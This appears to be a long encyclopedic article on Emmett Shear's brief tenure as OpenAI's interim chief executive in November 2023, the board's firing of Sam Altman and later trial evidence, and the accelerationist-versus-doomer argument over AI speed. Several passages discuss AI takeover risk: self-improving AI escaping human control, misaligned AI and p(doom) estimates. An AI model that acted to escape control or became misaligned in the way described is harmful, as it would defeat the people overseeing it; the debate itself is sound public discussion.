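# Emmett Shear's three days as interim CEO of OpenAI and the accelerationist backlash, November 2023

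## How OpenAI's board came to appoint Emmett Shear

Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, was interim chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for about three days in November 2023. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November. On Sunday the 19th they appointed Shear, the second person to hold the post after Altman, and by late Tuesday they had agreed to take Altman back. While in the post, Shear had to explain a firing he had played no part in, and people who wanted AI built as fast as possible attacked him for having called for slower development.

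### A nonprofit in charge of a company

In an ordinary company the directors answer to shareholders, who can vote them out. At OpenAI nobody stood above the directors. The founders had set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks. (The term is "often vaguely defined", as Field of The Verge remarks in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, and a good deal of OpenAI's history turns on it.)

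Research of this kind costs more than donors were likely to give, so in 2019 OpenAI added a commercial arm that could take investors' money. The nonprofit kept control of it. In the statement announcing Altman's departure, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and noted that its independent directors held no equity. Microsoft had invested $13 billion by then and owned a minority stake in the commercial arm, but it had no seat on the board and no vote on its members. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission, and they could dismiss the chief executive if they thought he was hindering it, even over the objections of investors or staff.

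Under OpenAI's bylaws, a majority of the directors could remove a director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, leaving six: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; and three outsiders. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A majority required four votes, and four directors wanted Altman removed.

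### The slang of the dispute

By 2023, people in and around the AI industry had been arguing for some time, in their own jargon, about how fast to build AI. Most of what people wrote about Shear that November is hard to follow without knowing that jargon.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with available resources. Some of its members work on risks from AI. Toner and McCauley both had ties to the movement, so its opponents quickly attributed the firing to its influence. A "doomer" is someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity. The word is usually an insult, though Shear has called himself one. Doomers often compare their estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction.

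The opposing camp was effective accelerationism (written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack"), an online movement begun in 2022 which holds that technology, and AI above all, should advance as fast as possible. Its adherents call anyone who wants AI slowed a "decel", short for decelerationist. Its best-known advocate posted on X (formerly Twitter) as Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder. He was still anonymous during Shear's three days as interim CEO. In December 2023, Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

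### Friday to Sunday

The four directors signed the document ending Altman's employment on Thursday 16 November. The date comes from Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, which reviews evidence from Musk v. Altman, the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders. On Friday OpenAI announced that, after a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. The announcement contained no example of what he had not been candid about.

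Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, immediately became interim chief executive, and the board said it expected a "seamless transition" while it looked for a permanent successor. Brockman was to step down as chairman but keep his job. He resigned within hours, writing "based on today's news, i quit", as O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press. Several senior researchers followed him the same day. Microsoft and the other investors had no advance notice, according to Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023), but Microsoft said it remained committed to OpenAI.

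By Saturday the board was negotiating with Altman, whom it had just fired. The Verge reported a deadline of 5pm Pacific time that day for a deal, and talk of mass resignations if there was none. The deadline passed without a deal. That night Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that OpenAI was "optimistic" that Altman and Brockman would return.

On Sunday the two men were back in the San Francisco headquarters, meeting executives. Murati and other senior executives wanted the whole board to resign as part of a deal for Altman's return, Fortune (2023) reported, citing Bloomberg, and a replacement board was already taking shape, with Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and someone from Microsoft. The directors had at one stage agreed in principle to resign, but they and Altman's side could not agree on their successors. Semafor's *Former Twitch Chief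 Executive Emmett Shear to become interim CEO at OpenAI* (2023) reports that this disagreement ended the talks. People familiar with the talks told Semafor that there was still hope of Altman's return as late as 5pm Pacific on Sunday.

Meanwhile, Murati was using her position as interim CEO to reverse Altman's removal, which was a problem for the directors who had appointed her. Robison (2023), in *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO*, reported that she was planning to rehire both Altman and Brockman. When Altman texted her that night to ask whether D'Angelo knew she had rehired him, she said D'Angelo knew.

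Toner testified at the 2026 trial that Murati had not wanted to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the firing, and had failed to see that her own support would have legitimized it. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner has an obvious interest in attributing the plan's failure to Murati's lack of support. Whoever was at fault, the directors needed to find another chief executive quickly if they meant to keep Altman out.

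### The search, and "rando twitch guy"

Before Shear accepted, the board offered the job to Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub who had become a prolific investor in AI startups, and to Alex Wang, co-founder and chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Both declined, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to The Information. The board also approached Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to co-found its rival Anthropic, and suggested that the two companies might merge if he took over from Altman. The idea "didn't get very far", wrote Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information, who counted four executives approached, including Shear. These reports rest on unnamed sources, but they are specific and date from the days of the crisis.

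Altman learned of the choice from Murati. The two exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours that Sunday and Monday, which became evidence at the trial. Early on, Altman told her that D'Angelo was still trying to get the board to agree to "a configuration", and that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo it wouldn't work. Later, while Murati was in a meeting with the directors, Altman asked her whether things looked "directionally good or bad". "Directionally very bad," she replied. "Sam this is very bad." She told him that the board did not want him to join the meeting, had explained to her why he could not be chief executive, and wanted a new one in place that night, "not me". When Altman asked who it was, Murati wrote, "New guy is rando twitch guy."

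The line made Shear briefly famous again two and a half years later. Fortune (2026) reported that the texts spread as memes during the trial, and Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* noted that people had set them to music with an AI song generator.

It is unclear when she sent it. Field puts Altman's "directionally good or bad" message at around 2:30am on Monday, with the rest following, but that can't be Pacific time because Shear's appointment was already public by then. Robison reported it at 11:55pm Eastern on Sunday, which is 8:55pm Pacific, and VentureBeat had Nadella confirming Shear's arrival just before midnight. Eastern time doesn't fit much better, since 2:30am Eastern is 11:30pm in San Francisco, still well after the news was out. If the time is in UTC, which many computer systems use for their records, Altman sent the message at 6:30pm Pacific on Sunday.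 That is about an hour and a half after the last reported hopes of a deal and a couple of hours before the press had Shear's name. The use of UTC is an inference from the surrounding reports, but no other explanation seems to fit.

If it is right, the board was probably looking for a new chief executive on Sunday while it was still negotiating with Altman. At 5pm people close to the talks still thought he might return, but by about 6:30pm Murati knew the name of his replacement. It seems unlikely that the board made all its approaches within those ninety minutes, given the size of the offers. Altman seems to have been taken aback. He asked Murati why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

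Late that evening Sutskever told staff that Altman would not return and that Shear would take over. In a message of its own the board called its decision to remove Altman the "only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". OpenAI was now on its third chief executive in three days, as Henshall (2023) observed in TIME's profile, *Who Is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's New CEO?*

### Why Shear?

Shear, who was 40, had been in the first group of founders that Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley startup incubator, took on in 2005. Two years later he co-founded the company that became Twitch, and in 2014 he and his partners sold it to Amazon for nearly $1 billion, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. He continued to run Twitch until March 2023, when he left to spend time with his newborn son. He had never run an AI laboratory, and for the seven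 months before OpenAI called, he had been a partner at Y Combinator advising startups, according to the trade publication afaqs! (2023).

Murati saw Shear as a "rando," but Altman can't have, because he and Shear had both been in Y Combinator's first group. Altman was there with a location-sharing startup called Loopt, and he later ran the incubator for five years.

The board published no reasons for choosing Shear, and what is on record is mostly circumstance. The directors wanted someone other than Murati in the job that night, and at least two people had turned them down. Shear was free, had run a large technology company for over a decade, and was willing to decide fast. *What to know about new OpenAI interim CEO Emmett Shear* (Zahn, 2023) reports that he had received the offer only hours before he announced that he had taken it. He explained, "Ultimately I felt that I had a duty to help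 if I could."

Many people guessed at the time that the board picked Shear for his views, since he had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI. Semafor wrote that this aligned him with the concerns of some of the directors, particularly Sutskever. The board's approach to Amodei fits that explanation. He had left OpenAI partly because he thought it was commercialising its technology too quickly, and Palazzolo thought the choice would have made some sense for that reason. Murati's texts to Altman provide a little more evidence. She told him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just didn't want his "hand on agi". But she was describing their mood in the middle of a crisis, to the man they had fired, and her texts don't explain what they wanted from his replacement.

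The other names on the list cast doubt on the theory that Shear's opinions were a condition of getting the job. Neither Friedman nor Wang was known for asking for AI to slow down. Friedman invested in AI startups, and Wang's company sold its services to the firms building the models. If either had said yes, it would have been very hard to describe the appointment as a victory for the doomers. Murati doesn't fit the theory either, since the board's first announcement praised her long service and knowledge of the business as well as her experience in AI policy. Still, Shear's opinions may well have reassured Sutskever or Toner once his name came up.

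## What Shear said about Altman's firing, and what later evidence shows

Shear published a long post on X at 1:01am Pacific time on Monday 20 November, about four hours after the first reports of his appointment. It was his first statement as chief executive and also served as a message to staff.

He wrote that he took the job because he considered OpenAI one of the most important companies in existence. He had spent Sunday talking to the board and a few major partners and listening to employees. He used much of the post to reassure readers that the partnership with Microsoft was strong, that customers would go on getting good service, and that he had "nothing but respect" for what Altman and his colleagues had built. But he also wrote that the directors who had just hired him had handled the process and communications around Altman's removal "very badly", and that this had "seriously damaged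 our trust".

He then set out a plan for the next 30 days. He would hire an independent investigator to write a full report on everything that had led up to that point. He would keep talking to employees, partners, investors and customers, and share the main things he learned. He would also rebuild the management team after the recent departures. Depending on the results, he was prepared to push for "significant governance changes". Governance at OpenAI meant the board, so the investigation would cover the only people who could dismiss him.

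Shear's postscript caused the most argument. He wrote that he had asked about the board's motives before accepting the job. "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety," he wrote, and its reasoning was "completely different from that". He added that he wasn't "crazy enough" to take the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. Accelerationists were already blaming a coup by safety advocates, and Shear plainly wanted to stop that story. But he didn't say what the board's reasoning was, and several people asked him for it in the replies.

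### "In the dark"

By Tuesday it was unclear how much Shear knew about the firing. Bloomberg's *Sam Altman, OpenAI Board Open Talks to Negotiate His Possible Return* (2023) cited people familiar with the matter who described even him as "in the dark". He had reportedly told people close to OpenAI that he didn't plan to "stick around if the board can't clearly communicate to him in writing" why it had fired Altman.

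That sentence circulated in two versions. The Irish Times' *Sam Altman, OpenAI board open talks on his possible return* (2023), a reprint of Bloomberg's story, includes the words "in writing". Horetski, in *Emmett Shear threatening to leave OpenAI* for the gaming site Dexerto, quoted the sentence without them. The reprint lacks a paragraph that Bloomberg added in a later update, so the words were in the story before that update. Horetski may have used a still earlier version or dropped the words himself. He also changed the meaning by writing in his headline that Shear was threatening to leave if the board couldn't "prove" Altman's wrongdoing. Bloomberg had reported a weaker demand, for the board's reasoning.

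The simplest way to reconcile this with Shear's claim that he had checked the reasoning before he accepted is that the board may have given him only an outline of its reasons. According to Field, the directors had told staff on Sunday that "Sam's behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. If Shear heard something similar, he knew enough to rule out a quarrel over safety, but not enough to defend the decision with specific examples. Employees wanted those examples, and by Monday most of them were threatening to quit.

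Shear may also have heard a full account and asked for it "in writing" so that the directors would be committed to it. Such a document would have been useful to a chief executive about to commission an investigation. But this reading relies heavily on two words from unnamed sources, and it is hard to reconcile with the same sources' claim that he was uninformed.

Another possibility is that Shear asked for specifics and the board refused. The directors were certainly reticent with others. Nadella said publicly that he had received no explanation. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives said the executive team would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. Murati later testified that she had pressed for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times'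 *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Murati, however, was not short of information. On Sunday night she had texted Altman that the directors had walked her through "all the reasons", and by Toner's account Murati's own complaints had been a significant factor in their decision. She seems to have wanted a justification that the board would defend in front of the staff, and Shear may have wanted the same. A fairly natural guess is that the directors were protecting their sources. Much of their material came from Murati and Sutskever, and written examples could have exposed them both. Toner complained that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team about her part in the decision.

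It seems most likely that Shear got an outline on Sunday, found by Monday that he couldn't run the company on it, and asked for more. Some caution about the report is warranted, because it appeared during negotiations and it helped Altman's side to have a chief executive who couldn't get an explanation from his own board. If it is accurate, Shear was negotiating for the board without being able to explain its decision, since according to Bloomberg he was representing D'Angelo and the board in those talks.

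### The word "specific"

Meanwhile, people who followed AI safety closely were studying the postscript word by word. Some of them reasoned that if the firing had nothing to do with safety, Shear would have said so. Because he wrote a narrower sentence, they thought the broader one was presumably false and safety must have played some part. Perhaps the directors didn't object to any particular decision of Altman's, but had a general worry about him that, at least in Sutskever's view, was relevant to safety.

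Other facts seemed to fit a safety explanation. The directors kept their reasons private even as the staff prepared to walk out, which suggested that the reasons wouldn't win the staff back. A worry about safety might not have persuaded them if most were keen to press ahead. Such a worry could also explain why Sutskever signed the employees' letter on Monday, against the board he sat on. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and someone who feared what Altman might do with AGI would rather have him at OpenAI than at Microsoft.

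Shear may not have meant much by the word "specific". He was writing at one in the morning after a day spent, as he put it, "drinking from the firehose", and tired people put in words they don't need. If he had used the word to avoid denying a general concern about safety, he would be unlikely to have gone on to call the real reasoning completely different. And if he didn't know why Altman was fired, even careful wording on his part isn't evidence of the reason.

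A month later he repeated the claim without the adjective. In *If AI were up to Emmett Shear* (2023), an interview published by the financial technology company Mercury, he was asked whether the dispute had been between AI factions. He said he didn't think there was "any significant difference between what Sam believes and what the board believes" about timelines or danger. This claim is broader than the post and removes most of the basis for the close reading. It is also less confident, because Shear pointed out that he couldn't see into anyone's brain and said only that he "saw no evidence" of such a difference. That counts for little if the board never explained itself to him properly, so his claim has to be checked against what other people knew.

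### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, oversaw the review (OpenAI, 2023). The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

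WilmerHale's review supports Shear on the main point. It found that the decision to fire Altman did not arise from concerns about "product safety or security, the pace of development", the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. It attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman. The lawyers also concluded that the board's announcement of 17 November, which accused Altman of a lack of candour, had accurately stated the directors' reasons. That conclusion doesn't settle whether the directors' view of Altman was right.

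WilmerHale's criticisms of the process were similar to Shear's. It found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry, and without warning key stakeholders or letting Altman respond. It also found that they had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, took this to mean that the board should not have fired him. That goes further than the wording, since a board can have good reasons for doing something it isn't obliged to do.

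Gerut makes a stronger point in noting that the summary doesn't explain where the loss of trust came from. Shear had promised a full report, but this investigation never produced a written one, according to Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker. The summary came from a committee of the board that took over when Altman returned, and that board had good reason to want the matter closed. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified in 2026 that the company had not told the public what really happened (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness, but it is difficult to disagree with her on this point.

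### What the directors said

Most of what the summary left out has come from the people who fired Altman. Toner gave her first long account on a podcast in May 2024. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reports that she said Altman had for years withheld information from the directors, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied to them outright. The directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that portrayed Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. She said Altman then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. Directors were already discussing whether to fire him. Toner disputed a popular theory that some technical advance had frightened the board.

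Some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety. Toner said Altman gave the board inaccurate information on several occasions about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for the directors to know how well those processes were working. OpenAI rejected her account and pointed to the later review, according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*.

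Toner told much the same story under oath in 2026. She said it started when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman, and that a "pattern of behavior", not any single action, led to the firing. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about the problem for about a year beforehand, Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. His 52-page memo to the board accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). When Musk's lawyer listed these witnesses and asked Altman whether he agreed with them, Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported.

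The former directors have an interest in defending the firing, after which three of them lost their seats, and their testimony suited Musk's lawyers. But their account has hardly changed since the Sunday of the crisis, when the board told staff about Altman's lack of transparency and there was no lawsuit to win. Murati, who wanted Altman back and had no need to justify the firing, also supports their account.

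Murati's evidence included an episode involving both honesty and safety. Altman told her that the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the deployment safety board, OpenAI's internal panel for reviewing new models before release. She checked with Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and found that his account didn't match Altman's. When a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Murati made sure that the model went through the review anyway, and she described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related".

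Musk's side treated such episodes as more serious. His lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer, whom Musk's lawyers were paying $1,500 an hour, replied that no board could accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. But the question was hypothetical, and if Murati was talking about the same model, it did get a safety review.

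A firmer example is a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft released in India, through its Bing search engine, before the deployment safety board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts this among the red flags that led to the firing. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who worked on preparing for AGI, testified that the model posed no great risk in itself, but she thought the company needed to get into the habit of following its safety processes before it had more powerful models to release. This may reconcile the directors' complaints with WilmerHale's finding on "product safety", since someone can believe a product is safe and still object that nobody followed the procedure for checking it.

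None of these witnesses described a dispute over how dangerous AI is or how fast OpenAI should build it. Even the complaint about ChatGPT was that Altman had launched it without telling the board, and a director with no fear of AI could have objected to that. So Shear was right that the board hadn't fired Altman over a disagreement on safety, and his statement would have been true without the word "specific".

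Shear's phrase "completely different" was too strong, though. The directors believed that Altman had misled them about safety procedures, among other things, and they cared about this partly because of what they thought AI would become. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just when "the stakes" were "going to get a lot higher". The people who suspected that Shear's sentence left something out were correct, but they wrongly assumed it was a disagreement about AI. The directors' complaint was that they couldn't believe what Altman told them.

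## The accelerationist attack on Shear's views about slowing AI

The directors' real complaint about Altman was not public in November 2023, but Shear had spent much of the year arguing about AI on X. Anyone who wanted to show that doomers had taken over OpenAI could find quotations from him in a few minutes.

### What Shear had said before November

On 19 April 2023 Shear described e/acc as "the movement that rejects reality" and accused it of doing whatever was most convenient and "self-enriching". Vice resurfaced the post, along with several others from that year, in *‘I’m a Doomer’* the day after his appointment.

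He gave a longer account of his views in June, on a podcast called The Logan Bartlett Show. Humans dominate the planet because they are smarter than the other animals, he argued, so "intelligence is power". An AI able to design a better AI might keep improving until nobody could rein it in. Bartlett mentioned Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and who put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Shear's response, as BGR's *OpenAI’s new CEO Emmett Shear* (2023) reported it, was that this "should cause you to s–t your pants". (Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).)

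In the same interview, Shear put his own p(doom) "between 5 and 50" percent, according to 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic*. He called the range his "bid-ask spread", a trader's term for the gap between what buyers offer and sellers want, to show how unsure he was. He accepted the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher best known for predicting that AI will kill everyone, but didn't share Yudkowsky's certainty. Shear later shared a clip of the interview and wrote that it "more or less captures my high level beliefs".

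In July Shear called himself "a techno-optimist who ALSO believes" that human-level AI might be catastrophically dangerous. Many accelerationists would regard that as a contradiction, but Shear thought the fear followed from the optimism. Anyone who expects engineers to build a machine smarter than themselves has to ask what it will do, which people who doubt that AI will ever amount to much have no reason to worry about. The argument only works if a more capable machine is also harder to control, which the accelerationists dispute.

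In August, Shear wrote more bluntly that he was a doomer and "basically e/acc on literally everything except the attempt" to build human-level AI, which he compared to a pit trap with spikes on the road to progress. In September, he said that if AI was moving at a speed of 10 and a pause meant 0, he thought the right speed was 1 or 2. Nobody measures AI progress on such a scale, but taken literally, this is a cut of 80 to 90%, so a year's progress would take five to ten years.

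### Posts about the firing and posts about Shear

The accelerationists' best-known posts from that weekend came before Shear's appointment, so they can't have been about him. Lichtenberg (2023) had collected them in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* by 2:19pm Eastern time on Sunday 19 November, when the board was still looking for a chief executive.

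Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted "E/acc!" on Saturday afternoon. He also reposted a thread started by Matt Parlmer, the founder of General Fabrication. Parlmer told "Doomer people" that they had "shot [their] shot with this ridiculous stunt" and that polite society was ready to throw them out. Beff Jezos replied to Parlmer that this had always been the plan: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." He wrote that nobody would trust effective altruists or doomers again, and advised his followers to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly".

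Others were angrier or gloomier. On Friday evening the AI entrepreneur Christian Lewis called the firing a "doomer terrorist opening salvo", according to Dodds in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*. Whole Mars Catalogue, a fan account for Elon Musk, posted that the doomers had won. The investor David Sacks proposed replacing the directors with founders and investors who had "skin in the game" and turning the nonprofit into an ordinary corporation.

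These critics were all guessing at the board's motives, as was nearly everyone else. Axios' *Who is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new interim CEO after Altman's ouster* (2023) attributed the firing to a "culture clash" over the pace of development. Shear denied on Monday that safety was the reason. Quillette's *To Accelerate or Decelerate AI* listed his denial, and a similar one from Microsoft, among the grounds for suspecting that it was, so it is hard to see what evidence could have counted against the theory by then.

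On 20 November, Jezos called Shear himself an "Absolute weapons-grade Decel". The label was accurate by the movement's own usage, since Shear had said in September that AI development should slow down. But Jezos did not argue in the post that slowing down would be a mistake.

Named accelerationists other than Jezos who attacked Shear personally are hard to find. The posts by Andreessen, Parlmer and Sacks that the press quoted were about the board. The movement's hostility to people with Shear's opinions is very well documented, but the evidence of its hostility to Shear himself comes mostly from Jezos.

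Hardly anyone disputed his p(doom) directly either. Journalists paid more attention to the number than accelerationists did. BGR wrote that "an AI doomer has taken the reins", and 404 Media thought his appointment made sense given how much he agreed with Yudkowsky, who had once named a character after him in a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. The only critic that clearly objected to the estimate itself was Inside Telecom, which called it "fence-sitting" in *Does the Appointment of this Prophet of Doom Foretell OpenAI's Future?* and would have trusted Shear more if he had said 98%. The article also got the range wrong, giving the lower figure as 2.

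### The case for going fast

The accelerationists had better arguments than the ones they used that weekend. Andreessen had made one of them in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. As Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reports, he argued that AI could save a great many lives, since medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what people and machines could do together. He concluded that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

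The word "murder" is silly, but the harm from delay is real. Suppose that ten years of AI progress at full speed would produce a cure for some disease. At Shear's preferred speed, the cure would take fifty to a hundred years, and all the deaths from the disease in the meantime would have to count against slowing down.

Fortune (2023) objected that hardly anyone was asking to slow AI in science and medicine, and that AI might end lives as well as save them. Shear could have made the same objection, because he wanted to slow only the attempt to build human-level AI. His exemption protects other research only if that research can proceed separately. If the same general-purpose models lead both to new medicines and to human-level AI, slowing one will slow the other, and Andreessen's argument that slowing AI causes preventable deaths applies to Shear's proposal too.

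A second argument, about who gets to decide, goes back to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a founding text of the movement by Beff Jezos from July 2022. In it, Jezos borrows the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. He applies this to companies and technologies, arguing that the more different things people try, the faster society finds out what works, so a regulator who narrows the range of experiments slows discovery. On this view, regulators also have to steer a chaotic system with simple models and incomplete information, and if power sits at the top of a hierarchy, one corrupt or mistaken person there can do enormous damage.

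Jezos, by then known to be Guillaume Verdon, thought OpenAI had just proved him right. "We almost lost OpenAI to this ideology," he told the podcaster Lex Fridman a few weeks later (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), adding that a couple of directors had had enough power to bring the organisation down. He was probably wrong about the ideology, but the example still supports his argument, because four people did nearly break up the leading AI company over a weekend. Shear himself told Mercury that OpenAI had "innovated a lot on governance" and that he wasn't sure this was a good idea.

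Fisher's theorem is a poor fit for this argument because fitness in biology means success at reproducing. Variety and competition select for what spreads, which may or may not be good for people. Fridman raised a version of this objection with Verdon, citing the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection will favour AIs over humans. Verdon replied that humans do the selecting by running the models that are useful to them, much as their ancestors turned wolves into dogs. He also wants whoever deploys an AI system to be liable for what it does, so that customers will avoid unreliable products and the market will reward safe ones.

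This is a reasonable account of how ordinary products get safer, because customers notice failures and survive them. But Shear was worried about a system that had improved itself past the point where anyone could withdraw it, and trial and error in the market can't correct that mistake.

Many accelerationists doubt that such a system is possible, which is probably their best argument against Shear. Quillette sets out several of their reasons. Physics limits how fast anything can process information. Intelligence may not be able to go much beyond the human level, and extra intelligence isn't always useful. A machine that planned to wipe out humanity would still have to carry out the plan, presumably with robots, and robotics advances more slowly than software. If any of these obstacles is large enough, Shear's argument fails at the step from human-level AI to something uncontrollable. He later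 answered that nobody had ever tried to build a mind much smarter than a human one, so there was no obvious reason to assume that the problem gets harder or easier beyond the human level.

Verdon also rejects p(doom) as a concept. He told Fridman that evolution has left people too ready to imagine frightening futures, and that small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so nobody can work out the odds. When doomers give him a number, he asks them to describe the chain of events and put a probability on each link, and he says one link is very often wildly unlikely. He wasn't talking about Shear, but this seems to be the closest any leading accelerationist has come to answering Shear's estimate of 5 to 50%.

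This answer does little to weaken Shear's view. His upper figure was ten times his lower one because he thought the future was hard to predict, and not knowing the odds is no reason to treat them as low. Verdon also broke his own rule when he went on to tell Fridman that a few people seizing control of AI was much more likely than the catastrophes doomers imagine, since that is an estimate of the odds.

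The two sides were closer on technical safety work than the insults suggest. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes Bayeslord, the movement's other pseudonymous founder, calling "reliability engineering" valuable and complaining about people who thought e/acc opposed alignment work. He said he just wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

### Shear's reply

Shear answered the accelerationists at length in December 2023, in a two-part interview for Mercury. The first part, Segan's *Emmett Shear on AI's culture wars*, mostly describes the factions. Shear sorted people by how powerful they expect AI to become and by whether they want to speed it up.

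| | Go fast | Slow down or regulate |
|---|---|---|
| AI is one more technology | Techno-optimists such as Andreessen | Critics of big tech, who would regulate AI as they would Facebook |
| AI will surpass humans | The original e/acc | Yudkowsky and effective altruists worried about extinction |

Shear placed himself nearest to the bottom right, though he thought human-level AI was further off than Yudkowsky did. On this map, Andreessen and Jezos both want to go fast, but for incompatible reasons. Andreessen doesn't expect AI to be dangerous, and Shear called people like him "techno-pessimists" because they expect so little of it. The original e/accs, according to Shear, do expect AI to surpass humans and perhaps replace them, and they don't mind. They agree with Yudkowsky about almost everything except whether that would be bad. Shear said that Yudkowsky had wanted to build a "machine god"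 himself in 2001, before realising that it would probably kill everyone.

Shear blamed Jezos for the confusion. He said Jezos had deliberately made the e/acc label attractive to people who liked technology, to win them over to an idea they would have rejected if he had stated it plainly. Investors such as Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, had then added "e/acc" to their names on X because they disliked regulation. By December so many had done this that the label was coming to mean ordinary techno-optimism, and Shear joked that he was now an e/acc too.

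He was right that the label covered two different groups. Dodds interviewed members of both. Nick Davidov, an investor, takes e/acc to mean curing the problems of progress with more progress, while Rohan Pandey, an engineer, believes that building AI fulfils "the fundamental thermodynamic will of the universe". Jezos did write in his 2022 notes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligent life needn't remain human.

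The charge of deliberate deception is weaker, because Jezos had published that sentence more than a year before most of the investors signed up. Shear was also unkind to say that e/accs would be content for an AI to turn everyone into "carbon dust". Verdon told Fridman that humans would most likely augment themselves with AI.

In June, Shear had given his p(doom), an estimate of the overall chance of doom. In the second part of the interview, Mercury's interviewer asked him a different question: if AI had already passed some threshold of self-improvement, how likely was the world to be stuck with misaligned AI? Shear said 1 to 50%. If anything, this estimate should be higher than the one in June, because it assumes that such an AI arrives and includes misaligned AIs that don't kill everyone. Yet his lower bound had fallen from 5% to 1%. Perhaps he had become less worried, but he was speaking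 off the cuff both times, and the difference probably doesn't mean much.

His change of mind about speed is clearer. In September he had wanted to cut the pace by at least 80%, but in December he was "not that into slowing down right now", because he thought human-level AI was still too far away. His 90% confidence interval for the arrival of general AI ran from four to forty years. He now thought the time to pause was just short of human level, when engineers could tinker with a nearly human-level system and learn how such minds work. He thought the AI might even help them, because it would have its own reasons to fear a smarter successor.

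The pause Shear wanted at that moment would be very hard to arrange, partly because every company would then be under the greatest pressure to keep going. In the same interview, he said he expected the first group to reach human-level AI to be almost impossible to catch, since it could set a hundred thousand artificial researchers to work on the next version.

Shear was also glad that building advanced AI still took a giant organisation, because he dreaded "some clever Ph.D." doing it alone on a laptop with nobody to check the work. Verdon wants every "kid in their mom's basement" to have access to powerful AI, so that no company or government can monopolise it. This disagreement is more serious than the one over labels. Shear mainly feared that people would lose control of AI, while Verdon was more worried about what a few people would do if they controlled it.

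### A decel in office?

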